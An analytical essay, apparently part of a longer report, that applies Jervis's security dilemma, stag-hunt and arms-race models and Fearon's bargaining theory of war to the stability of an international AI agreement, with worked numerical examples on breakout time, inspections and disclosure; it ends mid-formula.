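A government that expects a violation to be decisive will want to prepare for one, but its rival may see the preparations as a threat and respond with its own. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, which arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make another state less secure. Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with the British navy, which had to be large enough to protect Britain's own trade and could therefore cut off any other country's.

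### Frightened rivals and expansionist rivals

Jervis described two ways a state can bring about the conflict it wants to avoid. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security. One threatens or punishes the other to make it behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first decides that it was too lenient. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand. Its rival makes concessions to satisfy it, but the expansionist state sees them as weakness and demands more. It may then ignore a later warning, even though its rival means it.

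According to a set of MIT course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), conciliation is safer when both sides are frightened, but firmness is safer when one is expansionist.

Worst-case planning is harmful when the rival only wants security, but prudent when the rival intends to cheat. Suppose State A plans as if State B could break out of an AI agreement in four months, and keeps a large reserve of chips ready for training. If State B only wants security, it sees that State A could restart training within weeks, and builds a reserve too. This shortens State B's breakout time, which makes State A's worst case worse. But if State B intends to cheat as soon as it would benefit, State A's reserve lets it respond faster and makes a violation less attractive.

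State A often can't tell which rival it faces, because both kinds do many of the same things. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that State B is expansionist. An expansionist state would hide some chips nine times in ten, and a frightened one eight times in ten. If inspectors then find hidden chips, the official's estimate should rise only to about 33 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

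Officials also misread how a rival reacts to them. Jervis observes that leaders who think their own peaceful aims are obvious will treat any objection as proof that the rival is aggressive. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson compared any country that felt threatened by it to the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake, as British leaders did in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War.

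According to the MIT notes, concessions are riskier when the rival is strong enough to assume that its threats worked, when it knows that its demands are illegitimate, or when the concession adds to its power to take more. Chips add to that power, so relaxing export controls as a gesture of goodwill would be riskier than sharing a method for testing models.

### Whether attack has the advantage, and whether anyone can tell

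Jervis thought the severity of a security dilemma depended mainly on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This partly depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The other is whether a state can arm to defend itself without also gaining the means to attack. Together they give four possible worlds:

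| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Most dangerous, because even peaceful states must act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides can often be secure |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with warning | Safest |

Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the technology. Jervis argues that trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage in 1914, but European governments thought the side that attacked first would win quickly, so they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous world.

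In an AI agreement, attack would mean using a violation to gain power over a rival, and defence would mean preventing a rival from doing so. Chips are hard to classify because the same ones can be used to train a forbidden model or to find flaws in a country's own software so that it can repair them. Jervis treats immobility as the clearest sign of a defensive weapon, since a fort cannot invade anyone. Data centres are immobile, but the models trained in them can operate anywhere. A state might bury a data centre to protect it from sabotage, which would also protect a covert project until it finished. Jervis notes that fortifications can also support an attack, as when Hitler built a line of forts to keep France out while he dealt with other countries.

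AI research is also hard to sort into offensive and defensive work. Research on finding software vulnerabilities helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Methods for keeping a model under control are mainly protective, but they would also let a violator use a forbidden model with more confidence.

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In one paper, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI, like biology, is in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could not separate its military and civilian uses without learning secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a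 cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This could reduce suspicion of declared systems, but a covert project could use unmarked civilian hardware.

More optimistically, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) claims that a project specifically to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy. This is plausible if the project needs one of the world's largest data centres, but less so if a state could succeed with so few chips that they fall within the margin of error of an estimate of its national stock.

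Writers also disagree about whether attack would have the advantage. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues' volume, thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because the attacker could never test one realistically and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Jervis held that nuclear deterrence has much the same effect as a strong defence. If Fearon is right, a state that failed to notice a violation in time might lose a great deal, but its rival still couldn't safely invade it.

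### A game between two states

A simple game shows how trust and fear combine. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. State A's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but each would rather race than be the only one that holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that racing could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give the people running the project too much power at home. Because of these dangers, racing alone could be worth 3 instead of more than 4.

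Let q be the probability, in State A's judgement, that State B will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4q to State A. Racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which equals 2 + q. Restraint is at least as good when

4q ≥ 2 + q, or q ≥ 2/3.

State A should therefore hold back only if it thinks State B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If it put the likelihood at 60 per cent, it would race even though it prefers mutual restraint and thinks State B will probably hold back.

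A worst-case planner ignores q. The worst result of restraint is 0 and the worst result of racing is 2, so the planner races even when State B is 95 per cent likely to hold back. At that probability, restraint is worth 3.8 on average and racing only 2.95.

How much trust State A needs depends heavily on how bad it is to show restraint while State B races. If that outcome were worth −10 instead of 0, State A would have to be 92 per cent sure that State B would also show restraint. If it were worth 1, an even chance would be enough. Jervis makes the same point about states in general. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond, instead of having to choose at the same time.

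Breakout time enters the game through this payoff. Suppose State A has a chance s of discovering a violation in time, in which case it gets 2, as if both had raced. Restraint against a racer is then worth 2s on average. If the other payoffs stay the same, State A needs a q of at least

(2 − 2s) / (3 − 2s).

This is one half if State A has a 50% chance of discovering a violation in time, and one sixth if it has a 90% chance. But a planner who assumes the shortest plausible breakout time may set this chance, s, at zero and again demand two-thirds, however good the inspectors are likely to be.

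Trust can't prevent a race if racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. If the 3 were a 5, each state would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government may think it is in one if it believes that a lead in AI would be both decisive and safe. Cooperation can still be rational in a prisoner's dilemma that the players expect to repeat indefinitely, because a player who cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. But states couldn't expect that repetition in a race that one side could win permanently.

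### How a few committed racers can make everyone race

The two-state game leaves open where q comes from. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked it out for governments that know their own reasons for arming but not their rival's. Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each has a cost of building, c, which only it knows and which can be moral or political as well as financial. If neither builds, both get zero. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d, and one that builds alone gains μ before subtracting its cost. If a government expects its rival to build with probability p, it will build when

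c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

A government whose cost is below μ will build whatever its rival does. Such committed racers can be very rare and still have a large effect, because other governments have to allow for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 20 and μ is 0.1. Only one government in a hundred is then a committed racer. But a 1 per cent chance of facing one is enough to make any government with a cost below about 0.3 build, which is 3 per cent of governments. Each side can work this out about the other, and the reasoning continues:

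| Step of reasoning | Share of governments that would build |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 7 | 100% |

Both governments end up building, even if each has a cost near 10 and would much prefer that neither did. Officials reason their way to this decision before anyone acts, so they get no early warning while they could still stop the race.

The unravelling reaches every government when F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less. This requires enough governments at every step that are almost willing to build. If most governments have high costs, the process can stop. For example, if F(c) is (c/10)² and μ is raised to 1, 1 per cent of governments are again committed racers, but the share that would build settles below 2 per cent. A race remains possible if each side expects one.

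Jervis attributed spirals partly to leaders who do not understand the security dilemma, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders who understand it perfectly still race. This result depends on a wide range of possible rivals. Andrew Kydd's 1997 model has only greedy states and states that seek security, and if greedy states are rare enough, the security seekers have no reason to arm. The result also requires each government to be unsure of the other's costs. If everyone knew one government's costs, the other would have much less reason to fear it, and both could usually avoid arming.

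The model's other assumptions limit what it can show about an AI agreement. The governments choose once, at the same time, and nobody can detect a violation and respond. They also share a view of how rivals' costs are distributed and how large the loss d would be. The model therefore includes uncertainty about what the rival wants but not about how quickly it could break out. Doubt about breakout time could still make unravelling more likely, because a government that plans for a very short breakout time will fear a larger loss.

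Baliga and Sjöström found that talking can help a great deal, even when promises are unenforceable and even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants its rival to stay unarmed. Governments with fairly low costs of arming, just above those of the most aggressive, care most about matching what the rival does. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, these governments send an aggressive message, while reluctant governments and the most aggressive ones both send a peaceful message.

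If both governments send aggressive messages, each learns that the other is not a committed racer, and neither builds. If one sends an aggressive message and the other a peaceful one, both build. If both send peaceful messages, the reluctant governments do not build. When committed racers are rare enough, nearly all governments are reluctant, so the probability of a race falls from certainty to almost zero.

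A drawback of talking is that a reluctant government occasionally trusts an aggressive one and suffers the full loss. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Talking also doesn't help if governments ignore each other's messages, or if each would race even against a rival that held back. The US–China dialogue could therefore be useful without any means of enforcement, but only if neither government expects a decisive gain from racing alone.

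### Planning for what is possible or what is probable

Offensive realists, the best known of whom is John Mearsheimer, expect states to seek power whenever they can and have defended something close to worst-case planning. Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), sets out the case Mearsheimer and other realists make for planning around the possibility of conflict instead of its probability. They argue that war can destroy a state, so the harm from being unprepared has no clear limit. A government can never be certain of a rival's intentions, which may change anyway. No higher authority will rescue it, so it can rely only on its own preparations. Kirshner, in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, agrees that states have no guarantee against the worst, including conquest and annihilation.

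Brooks accepts that these conditions may exist but denies that they force a rational state to plan for the worst. Failing to match a rival's forces doesn't always lead to war, and matching them is expensive, so a state may reasonably accept a small military risk for a large economic gain. He cites Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s as states that made this trade. These examples are good evidence that states don't always plan for the worst, but weaker evidence that they are wise not to. Britain was at war by 1939, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

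Weighing probabilities and planning for the worst case lead to similar decisions when the possible loss is large enough. In the game above, a state that would get −10 from restraint against a racer should choose restraint only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that its rival will too, and few governments are that sure. If the loss were unlimited, even a tiny probability that the rival would race would justify racing. People who weigh probabilities can disagree with worst-case planners only if they think the loss is limited, or that racing could bring a comparable disaster.

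Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) builds on Jervis's two variables. The case for competing varies with the strength of the dilemma, and a state can sometimes protect itself better by cooperating. Kydd adds that a state can change its rival's estimate of its intentions through costly reassurance, a concession that a state planning aggression would be unwilling to make. Suppose a state gains 3 from being trusted. If it opens every data centre to inspectors, a compliant state loses 1 in exposed secrets, but a violator loses 5 because the inspectors would find its covert project. Only the compliant state gains overall, so its rival can learn from the offer. If both kinds of state lost 1, both would accept inspections and the rival would learn nothing.

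Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, thinks such reassurance is seldom safe. When defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive forces, so having them proves little and only a large concession is convincing. He concludes that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only if offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage. Offensive and defensive AI probably look too similar to meet the first condition. Giving up a few chips would convince nobody, and a state that gave up most of its chips might be unable to respond to a violation. Jervis's suggestion of dividing a large bargain into small steps would help. Each side could put a tenth of its chips under inspection, check that the other had done the same, and then continue, so neither would lose much if the other stopped.

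Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller argued in 2011 that misplaced certainty is a greater danger than uncertainty. They were concerned with leaders who are sure they know a rival's capabilities or intentions and stay sure despite contrary evidence. The American agencies' confidence about Iraq in 2002 and the Soviet belief that the United States was cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention are both examples. Worst-case planning could encourage the same error if officials come to treat the worst case as a description of the rival, which was Garthoff's objection. On this view, governments might behave more cautiously if their advisers reminded them how little they knew.

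### Arguments about an AI race

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, apply worst-case reasoning to events that AI might cause. They note that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends took. They want Washington to prepare for disruption from AI in the 2020s, and to act now to reduce risks and make the country more competitive.

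The paper's advice is milder than its title suggests. It says nobody can know how AI will develop, and it asks officials to debate strategy with humility. But Beijing would see the two kinds of step it proposes very differently, because better protection against AI-enabled pandemics would threaten nobody, whereas a faster American AI programme could start an arms spiral.

Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* treats uncertainty as a reason to cooperate. He argues that governments don't know what the next models will do, how well they will work in war, or what rivals have already stolen. In 2023, investigators discovered that a Chinese hacking operation called Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure for years. Since no state can be confident of winning, Drexler thinks rivals should prefer arrangements that protect both sides. He recommends inspections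 that confirm agreed facts without revealing other secrets, and a shift towards defensive weapons. He also warns that certainty could be worse than uncertainty, because a state sure it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

Drexler's argument works better against states that race out of ambition than against those that race out of fear. Doubt about winning makes racing alone less attractive. If that doubt lowered the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2 in the game above, State A would hold back when State B was at least 50 per cent likely to do the same, down from 67 per cent. But State A would still get 0 if it held back and State B raced, so a frightened government would still need some assurance that its rival would hold back. Drexler doesn't ask states to give up their current positions first, and says a late change to cooperation is compatible with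 racing in the meantime.

In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a quick and open race would shorten that period. Brundage replies that haste itself is the danger, because companies and governments skip safety and security work to stay ahead. He also warns that a state might strike first if it thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

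In the same volume, Karl Mueller explains why nuclear deterrence may not prevent such a strike, despite Fearon's confidence in it. Leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so a false belief that a rival is close to a disarming capability could be as dangerous as a true one. Mueller suggests that a state could discourage attacks on its AI projects by hardening or hiding them, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance such as greater openness. Under an agreement, hiding a project would undermine that reassurance.

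Kreps's argument also implies that an agreement to stop short of AGI could keep governments in the uncertain period for as long as the agreement lasted. They would have to rely on inspections and shared information to learn what an open race might have revealed.

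## Private information as a cause of war and treaty breakdown

Two states in a stag hunt should be able to avoid a race by talking, since both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) thought it far-fetched that two governments would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. When they do fail, something must be stopping them from sharing the information they need or from believing each other.

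### Why states can miss a bargain that both prefer

Fearon started from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory, and State A would win a war over it with probability p. Fighting costs State A an amount a and State B an amount b. War is then worth p − a to State A and 1 − p − b to State B. If they divide the prize peacefully and State A gets x, both do better than they would by fighting when

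p − a < x < p + b.

This range is a + b wide, so some peaceful division is better for both sides than war whenever fighting costs anything. This assumes that leaders don't enjoy all-or-nothing gambles and can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a bargain exists even if they can't divide it, because they could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the cost of fighting.

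A good explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides missed this bargain, and ignorance alone doesn't explain it. Suppose each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and that fighting would do it harm equal to 10 per cent of the prize's value. Each will demand at least 70 per cent of the prize, so no division can satisfy both. But they could compare what they know, agree on the odds and find a division that suits both. Fearon concluded that the cause of war must be whatever stops them from sharing information.

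For AI, this means that some kinds of uncertainty about breakout time are less dangerous than others. If nobody knows whether a new training method will work at a larger scale, two governments can still bargain, because neither has private information about it. The number of chips a state has hidden, however, is private information, which the state can conceal or exaggerate. Governments may also read the same evidence differently. Fearon attributed this to the limits of human reasoning and left it out of his strictly rational account, though he found it entirely plausible. Such differences may matter a great deal for AI, since competent researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress.

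States have reasons to bluff. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

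As with costly reassurance, a claim is more convincing if a bluffing state would be unwilling to make it. Mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation can meet this test, but both can also lead to war. Lindsey (2015) was more optimistic in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, pointing out that soldiers and leaders have often found ways to reveal their capabilities credibly with little sacrifice. For example, an AI developer could let foreigners test a model, though this would prove only the minimum it could do.

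Private information is also common in disputes that end peacefully. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

A small example shows how a government can knowingly accept a risk of war. State A offers State B a share of a prize worth 1, and State B either accepts or fights. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Only State B knows whether it is strong or weak.

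| State B | Chance that State B wins | Least that State B accepts | State A's payoff from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If State A offers 0.5, State B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and State A keeps 0.5. If State A offers 0.2, a weak State B accepts and State A keeps 0.8, but a strong State B fights and State A gets only 0.3. Let q be the probability, in State A's judgement, that State B is strong. The low offer is then worth

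0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q,

which is more than 0.5 when q is below 0.6. State A therefore makes the low offer if it thinks State B is less than 60 per cent likely to be strong, and accepts that probability of war. At q = 0.5, for example, the low offer is worth 0.55 on average, so State A accepts an even chance of war for an average gain of 0.05.

Asking State B would not help. A weak State B would gain 0.3 by persuading State A that it was strong, so State A has no reason to believe a claim of strength. A strong State B also has no reason to give up anything to prove it is strong, because it gets 0.5 whether it fights or settles.

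If g is the difference between State B's chances of winning when strong and when weak, and c is what fighting costs each side, State A makes the low offer when

q < g / (g + 2c).

If inspectors narrowed g from 0.3 to 0.1, this threshold would fall from 60 per cent to 33 per cent, and State A would make the safe offer in many cases where it would previously have gambled. Better estimates can reduce the danger even when they don't settle which kind of rival State A faces. Raising the cost of fighting to 0.3 for each state would lower the threshold by the same amount.

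### The same offer when breakout time is unknown

Suppose the two states are renegotiating an agreement that divides the advantage from advanced AI by setting how many chips each may use. The total advantage is worth 1. If talks fail, they race, and each loses 0.1 by doing so. State B would win the race with probability 0.6 if its breakout time is short and 0.3 if it is long. State A offers State B terms worth 0.2 if it thinks a short breakout time is less than 60 per cent likely. If State B's breakout time is short, it expects 0.5 from racing, so it rejects the terms and the agreement collapses.

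A worst-case planner would save the agreement here. The planner assumes that State B's breakout time is short, so it always offers 0.5, and State B always accepts. The same kind of planner always raced in the stag hunt because it had to choose between restraint and racing, and could not respond to fear with a concession.

Conceding also has disadvantages. State A gives 0.5 to a rival that would have accepted 0.2, and other rivals learn that they can gain by appearing able to break out quickly. Iran's leaders apparently hoped to benefit from being close to a bomb, but were attacked. A legislature might also refuse to ratify generous terms if most of its members thought the breakout time used to justify them was unlikely.

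In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) object to treating a technology race as a dispute over shares, because the winner might gain a very large and sudden advantage. Powell's idea of drawing lots could in principle get around this problem, but only if the loser kept its promise to let the other side build the technology alone.

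### When full knowledge would not prevent a war

The difficulty of keeping such a promise is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has private information. Powell thinks private information explains some wars poorly. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. After becoming more confident that it knew, it refused to concede more and went to war. By contrast, in the usual models of private information, a government that learns what would satisfy its rival always prefers to concede it, because fighting wastes part of the prize.

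Long wars are also hard to explain by private information. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides had usually learned a great deal about each other's strength.

Commitment problems often arise because power is shifting. Suppose State B will be stronger next year. It might promise to keep accepting today's terms, but both sides know that it will later be able to demand better ones. State A may therefore prefer to fight now. Powell shows that if the states care enough about the future and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, State A fights when State B's chance of winning is about to rise by an amount D such that

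D(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Fearon emphasises that State A may fight because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack.

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and commitment problems both raise the risk of pre-emptive war when a state is close to building superintelligence, but that commitment problems raise it more. The attack on Iran in June 2025 also fits a commitment problem better than private information, since inspectors still knew Iran's declared uranium stock well.

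Inspections can help with commitment problems by reducing the advantage of breaking an agreement first. Fearon shows that no peaceful terms will hold if a state's chance of winning is higher when it attacks first than when its rival does, and the difference exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If each side's losses equal 10% of the value of what is in dispute, no terms will hold once the difference exceeds 20 percentage points. If early detection reduced the difference to 10 points by shortening a violator's head start, some terms would hold.

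A rising state can also reassure its rival by limiting the sources of its future power. For example, it could put chips in another country's custody, but it could not give up what its engineers know.

### Attacking a project that may not exist

Private information and commitment problems can combine when a state can increase its power in secret. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which states choose to make. If rivals could see every investment, the threat of preventive war would deter states from investments that would shift power quickly. But a state that can hide its work may hope to finish before anyone responds, and a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence that the work exists.

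Suppose State A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that State B has a covert project. An attack would cost State A 10, and letting the project succeed would cost it 100, so it should attack if the chance of a project is above 10 per cent. Inspectors then search and find nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

| Chance that inspectors would find a project | Chance of a project after they find none | State A's better choice |
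|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | Attack |
| 70% | 11% | Attack |
| 90% | 4% | Wait |

With the weakest inspections in the table, State A attacks even though it thinks State B is 82 per cent likely to be innocent. State B then has less reason to comply, because compliance doesn't protect it. The same reasoning could lead State A to leave an AI agreement and restart its own programme instead of attacking.

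Uncertainty can also prevent a war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that models of commitment problems usually assume that states know how power will shift. When states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, they fight less often than those models predict.

Under the earlier threshold of 25 percentage points, State A fights if it is sure that State B's chance of winning will rise by 30 points. If it thinks that rise is only 50 per cent likely, and that otherwise nothing will change, the expected rise is 15 points, so State A does better to wait. A worst-case planner would treat the 30 points as certain and fight anyway. In this example, uncertainty helps to keep the peace, but only if the government weighs probabilities.

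Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a strong state that gets unreliable signals about how far a rival's weapons programme has advanced. In their model, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than whether the rival is arming at all. A state may tolerate a programme it thinks is ten years from success but attack one it thinks is a year away. Mistakes about how long the rival needs could therefore cause a war even if intelligence agencies are right that the programme exists.

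### Why states keep each other guessing

States create some of the uncertainty their rivals have about their strength. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) studies models in which two states begin with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain. In these models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

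In the bargaining example, no predictable choice is stable if a weak State B can secretly arm and become strong at a cost of 0.1. If State A expects State B to arm and offers 0.5, State B can stay weak, save the 0.1 and still collect 0.5. If State A expects State B to stay weak and offers 0.2, State B does better by arming and fighting, which leaves it with 0.4 after the cost of arming.

In equilibrium, State B arms 60 per cent of the time and State A makes the low offer a third of the time. They fight when State B has armed and State A makes the low offer, which happens 20 per cent of the time. Neither state has private information before State B decides whether to arm.

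A state under an AI agreement could secretly buy chips or practise a fast restart. Its rival would then be trying to estimate a breakout time that the state had deliberately made hard to predict.

In this example, openness would remove the risk of war but leave each side's average payoff the same as under secrecy. If State A could watch, State B would arm openly and accept an offer of 0.5, leaving it with 0.4 after the cost of the arms. State A would keep 0.5. This result depends on the simple way the two states bargain, but it shows how a government could see little to gain from disclosure. Meirowitz and Sartori use their theory to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and often disagree about the balance of power.

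### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections could reduce a state's uncertainty about its rival's AI breakout time, but they may also reveal information that would help the state attack that rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) treats this tradeoff as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers that state. Saddam Hussein was ambiguous about his weapons partly to manage the same tradeoff.

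Suppose State A will sign an agreement only if inspectors would have at least a 70 per cent chance of catching a covert project. State B worries about attack, so it can accept only enough access to give inspectors a 50 per cent chance. Both states might prefer an agreement that everyone kept, but no inspection system would be acceptable to both.

AI data centres could create this problem in several ways. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run might need to see what code the chips are running and how they are connected. They could learn unpublished methods or find a way to steal a model's weights. They might notice which power line or cooling plant a saboteur should hit. If they found that many of the chips didn't work, the rival could conclude the state was weaker than it had seemed and demand better terms.

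One response is privacy-preserving verification, which is meant to confirm that a state is obeying a rule without revealing anything else about its work. A data centre could record a cryptographic fingerprint of each training job, a short code that would expose any later change to the records. Inspectors would choose some jobs at random, and a sealed machine trusted by both sides would rerun parts of them and report only whether they matched the state's declaration. If this let State B accept a 70 per cent chance of detection, the two states in the example could sign a treaty.

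However, Baker and colleagues do not think such technical checks are secure yet, and both sides would also have to be sure that the sealed machine wasn't a spying device.

Privacy-preserving verification also protects commercial secrets better than secrets about physical sites, because inspectors would still visit those sites. To find undeclared data centres, inspectors might need access to military bases and other sites that a state has lawful reasons to keep closed. A state that fears an attack could therefore accept checks on its declared training runs but refuse a search for hidden chips.

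### When disclosure makes a technology race more dangerous

Even if inspections exposed no target, a state might become more reckless after learning how close its rival was. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this in a race between two states to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows its research, so its performance k is x − s. State A wins with probability

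exp(m·k_A) / [exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)],

where m is how decisive the race is. If State A's performance is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10 and 99 per cent when m is 50.

The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster that harms both states equally follows with probability 1 − s. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η measures enmity. Bitter enemies have more reason to cut corners, because losing is almost as bad for them as a disaster.

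Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which the two states' capabilities are unknown (neither state knows even its own), private (each knows only its own), or public (each knows both). The race is always at least as safe with unknown capabilities as with private ones, because states that can't tell whether they are ahead are unwilling to take much risk. Real governments usually know something about their own research, so the comparison between private and public capabilities is more useful.

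Disclosure can reduce or increase the danger, depending on the gap it reveals. The table applies the model's formulas to an extremely decisive race, in which the better performer always wins, with enmity at 0.9 and the leader's capability at 1 in both rows.

| Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if capabilities are private | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
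| 0.95 | 47% | 94% |

A leader that learns its rival is far behind can be fully careful, while one that learns its rival is just behind gives up almost all safety to stay in front. A leader that knows only its own capability takes the same risk in either case.

Which effect is larger depends on m. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, disclosure raises the average risk of disaster only when m is above about 6. At that value, the side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, disclosure lowers the average risk.

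The decisiveness of a small lead may change as a technology develops. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody knew how much extra effort would help. Scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was within reach, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development and privacy is safer near the end, when a small lead is more likely to decide the race.

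The historical examples give the model only limited support. The missile gap fits well, because Soviet secrecy led the United States to think it was far behind and rush its missile programme. The Space Race also fits, because the public launch of Sputnik showed two close competitors their relative positions. South Africa's secret bomb programme is a less convincing example of a small gap, because the country was far behind both superpowers.

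The model also doesn't let states choose what to disclose, spy on each other, or agree to mutual restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could be more useful in a longer relationship, where each state could make its behaviour depend on the other's. States in an AI agreement would need information for that purpose.

Still, disclosure could make things worse if an agreement later failed. If American and Chinese developers are only months apart, as public comparisons suggest, full access to each other's work might confirm to both governments that the race was close, just before it resumed. Inspectors who could report only whether either side was training a forbidden model would tell each government whether the other was complying, without revealing how far ahead or behind it was.

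## Expressing a rival's breakout time as a probability distribution

If inspectors could report only whether a rival was training a forbidden model, a government would be unsure how fast that rival could break out. It would still have to decide how often the inspectors should visit and whether to pay for a reserve programme. An estimate of "between four months and two years" helps little with either decision, because it does not show whether four months is a serious prospect or a very remote one. A probability distribution shows how likely each part of the range is.

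### From inputs to a breakout time

The analyst first defines the endpoint, because changing it changes the estimate even if nobody has learned anything new about the rival. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2040*, updated its forecast of when AI would automate coding, partly by changing the endpoint. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He reduced the task length to one year. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months.

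Estimates of the time left before breakout also depend on when the project starts. A reader's comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes the *AI 2040* team's estimate for a Chinese project that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins. Such a project would already have used a year of its breakout time when the agreement took effect, so an analyst who counted from the signing would overestimate the time left.

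Breakout time can then be split into two parts:

B = W / S,

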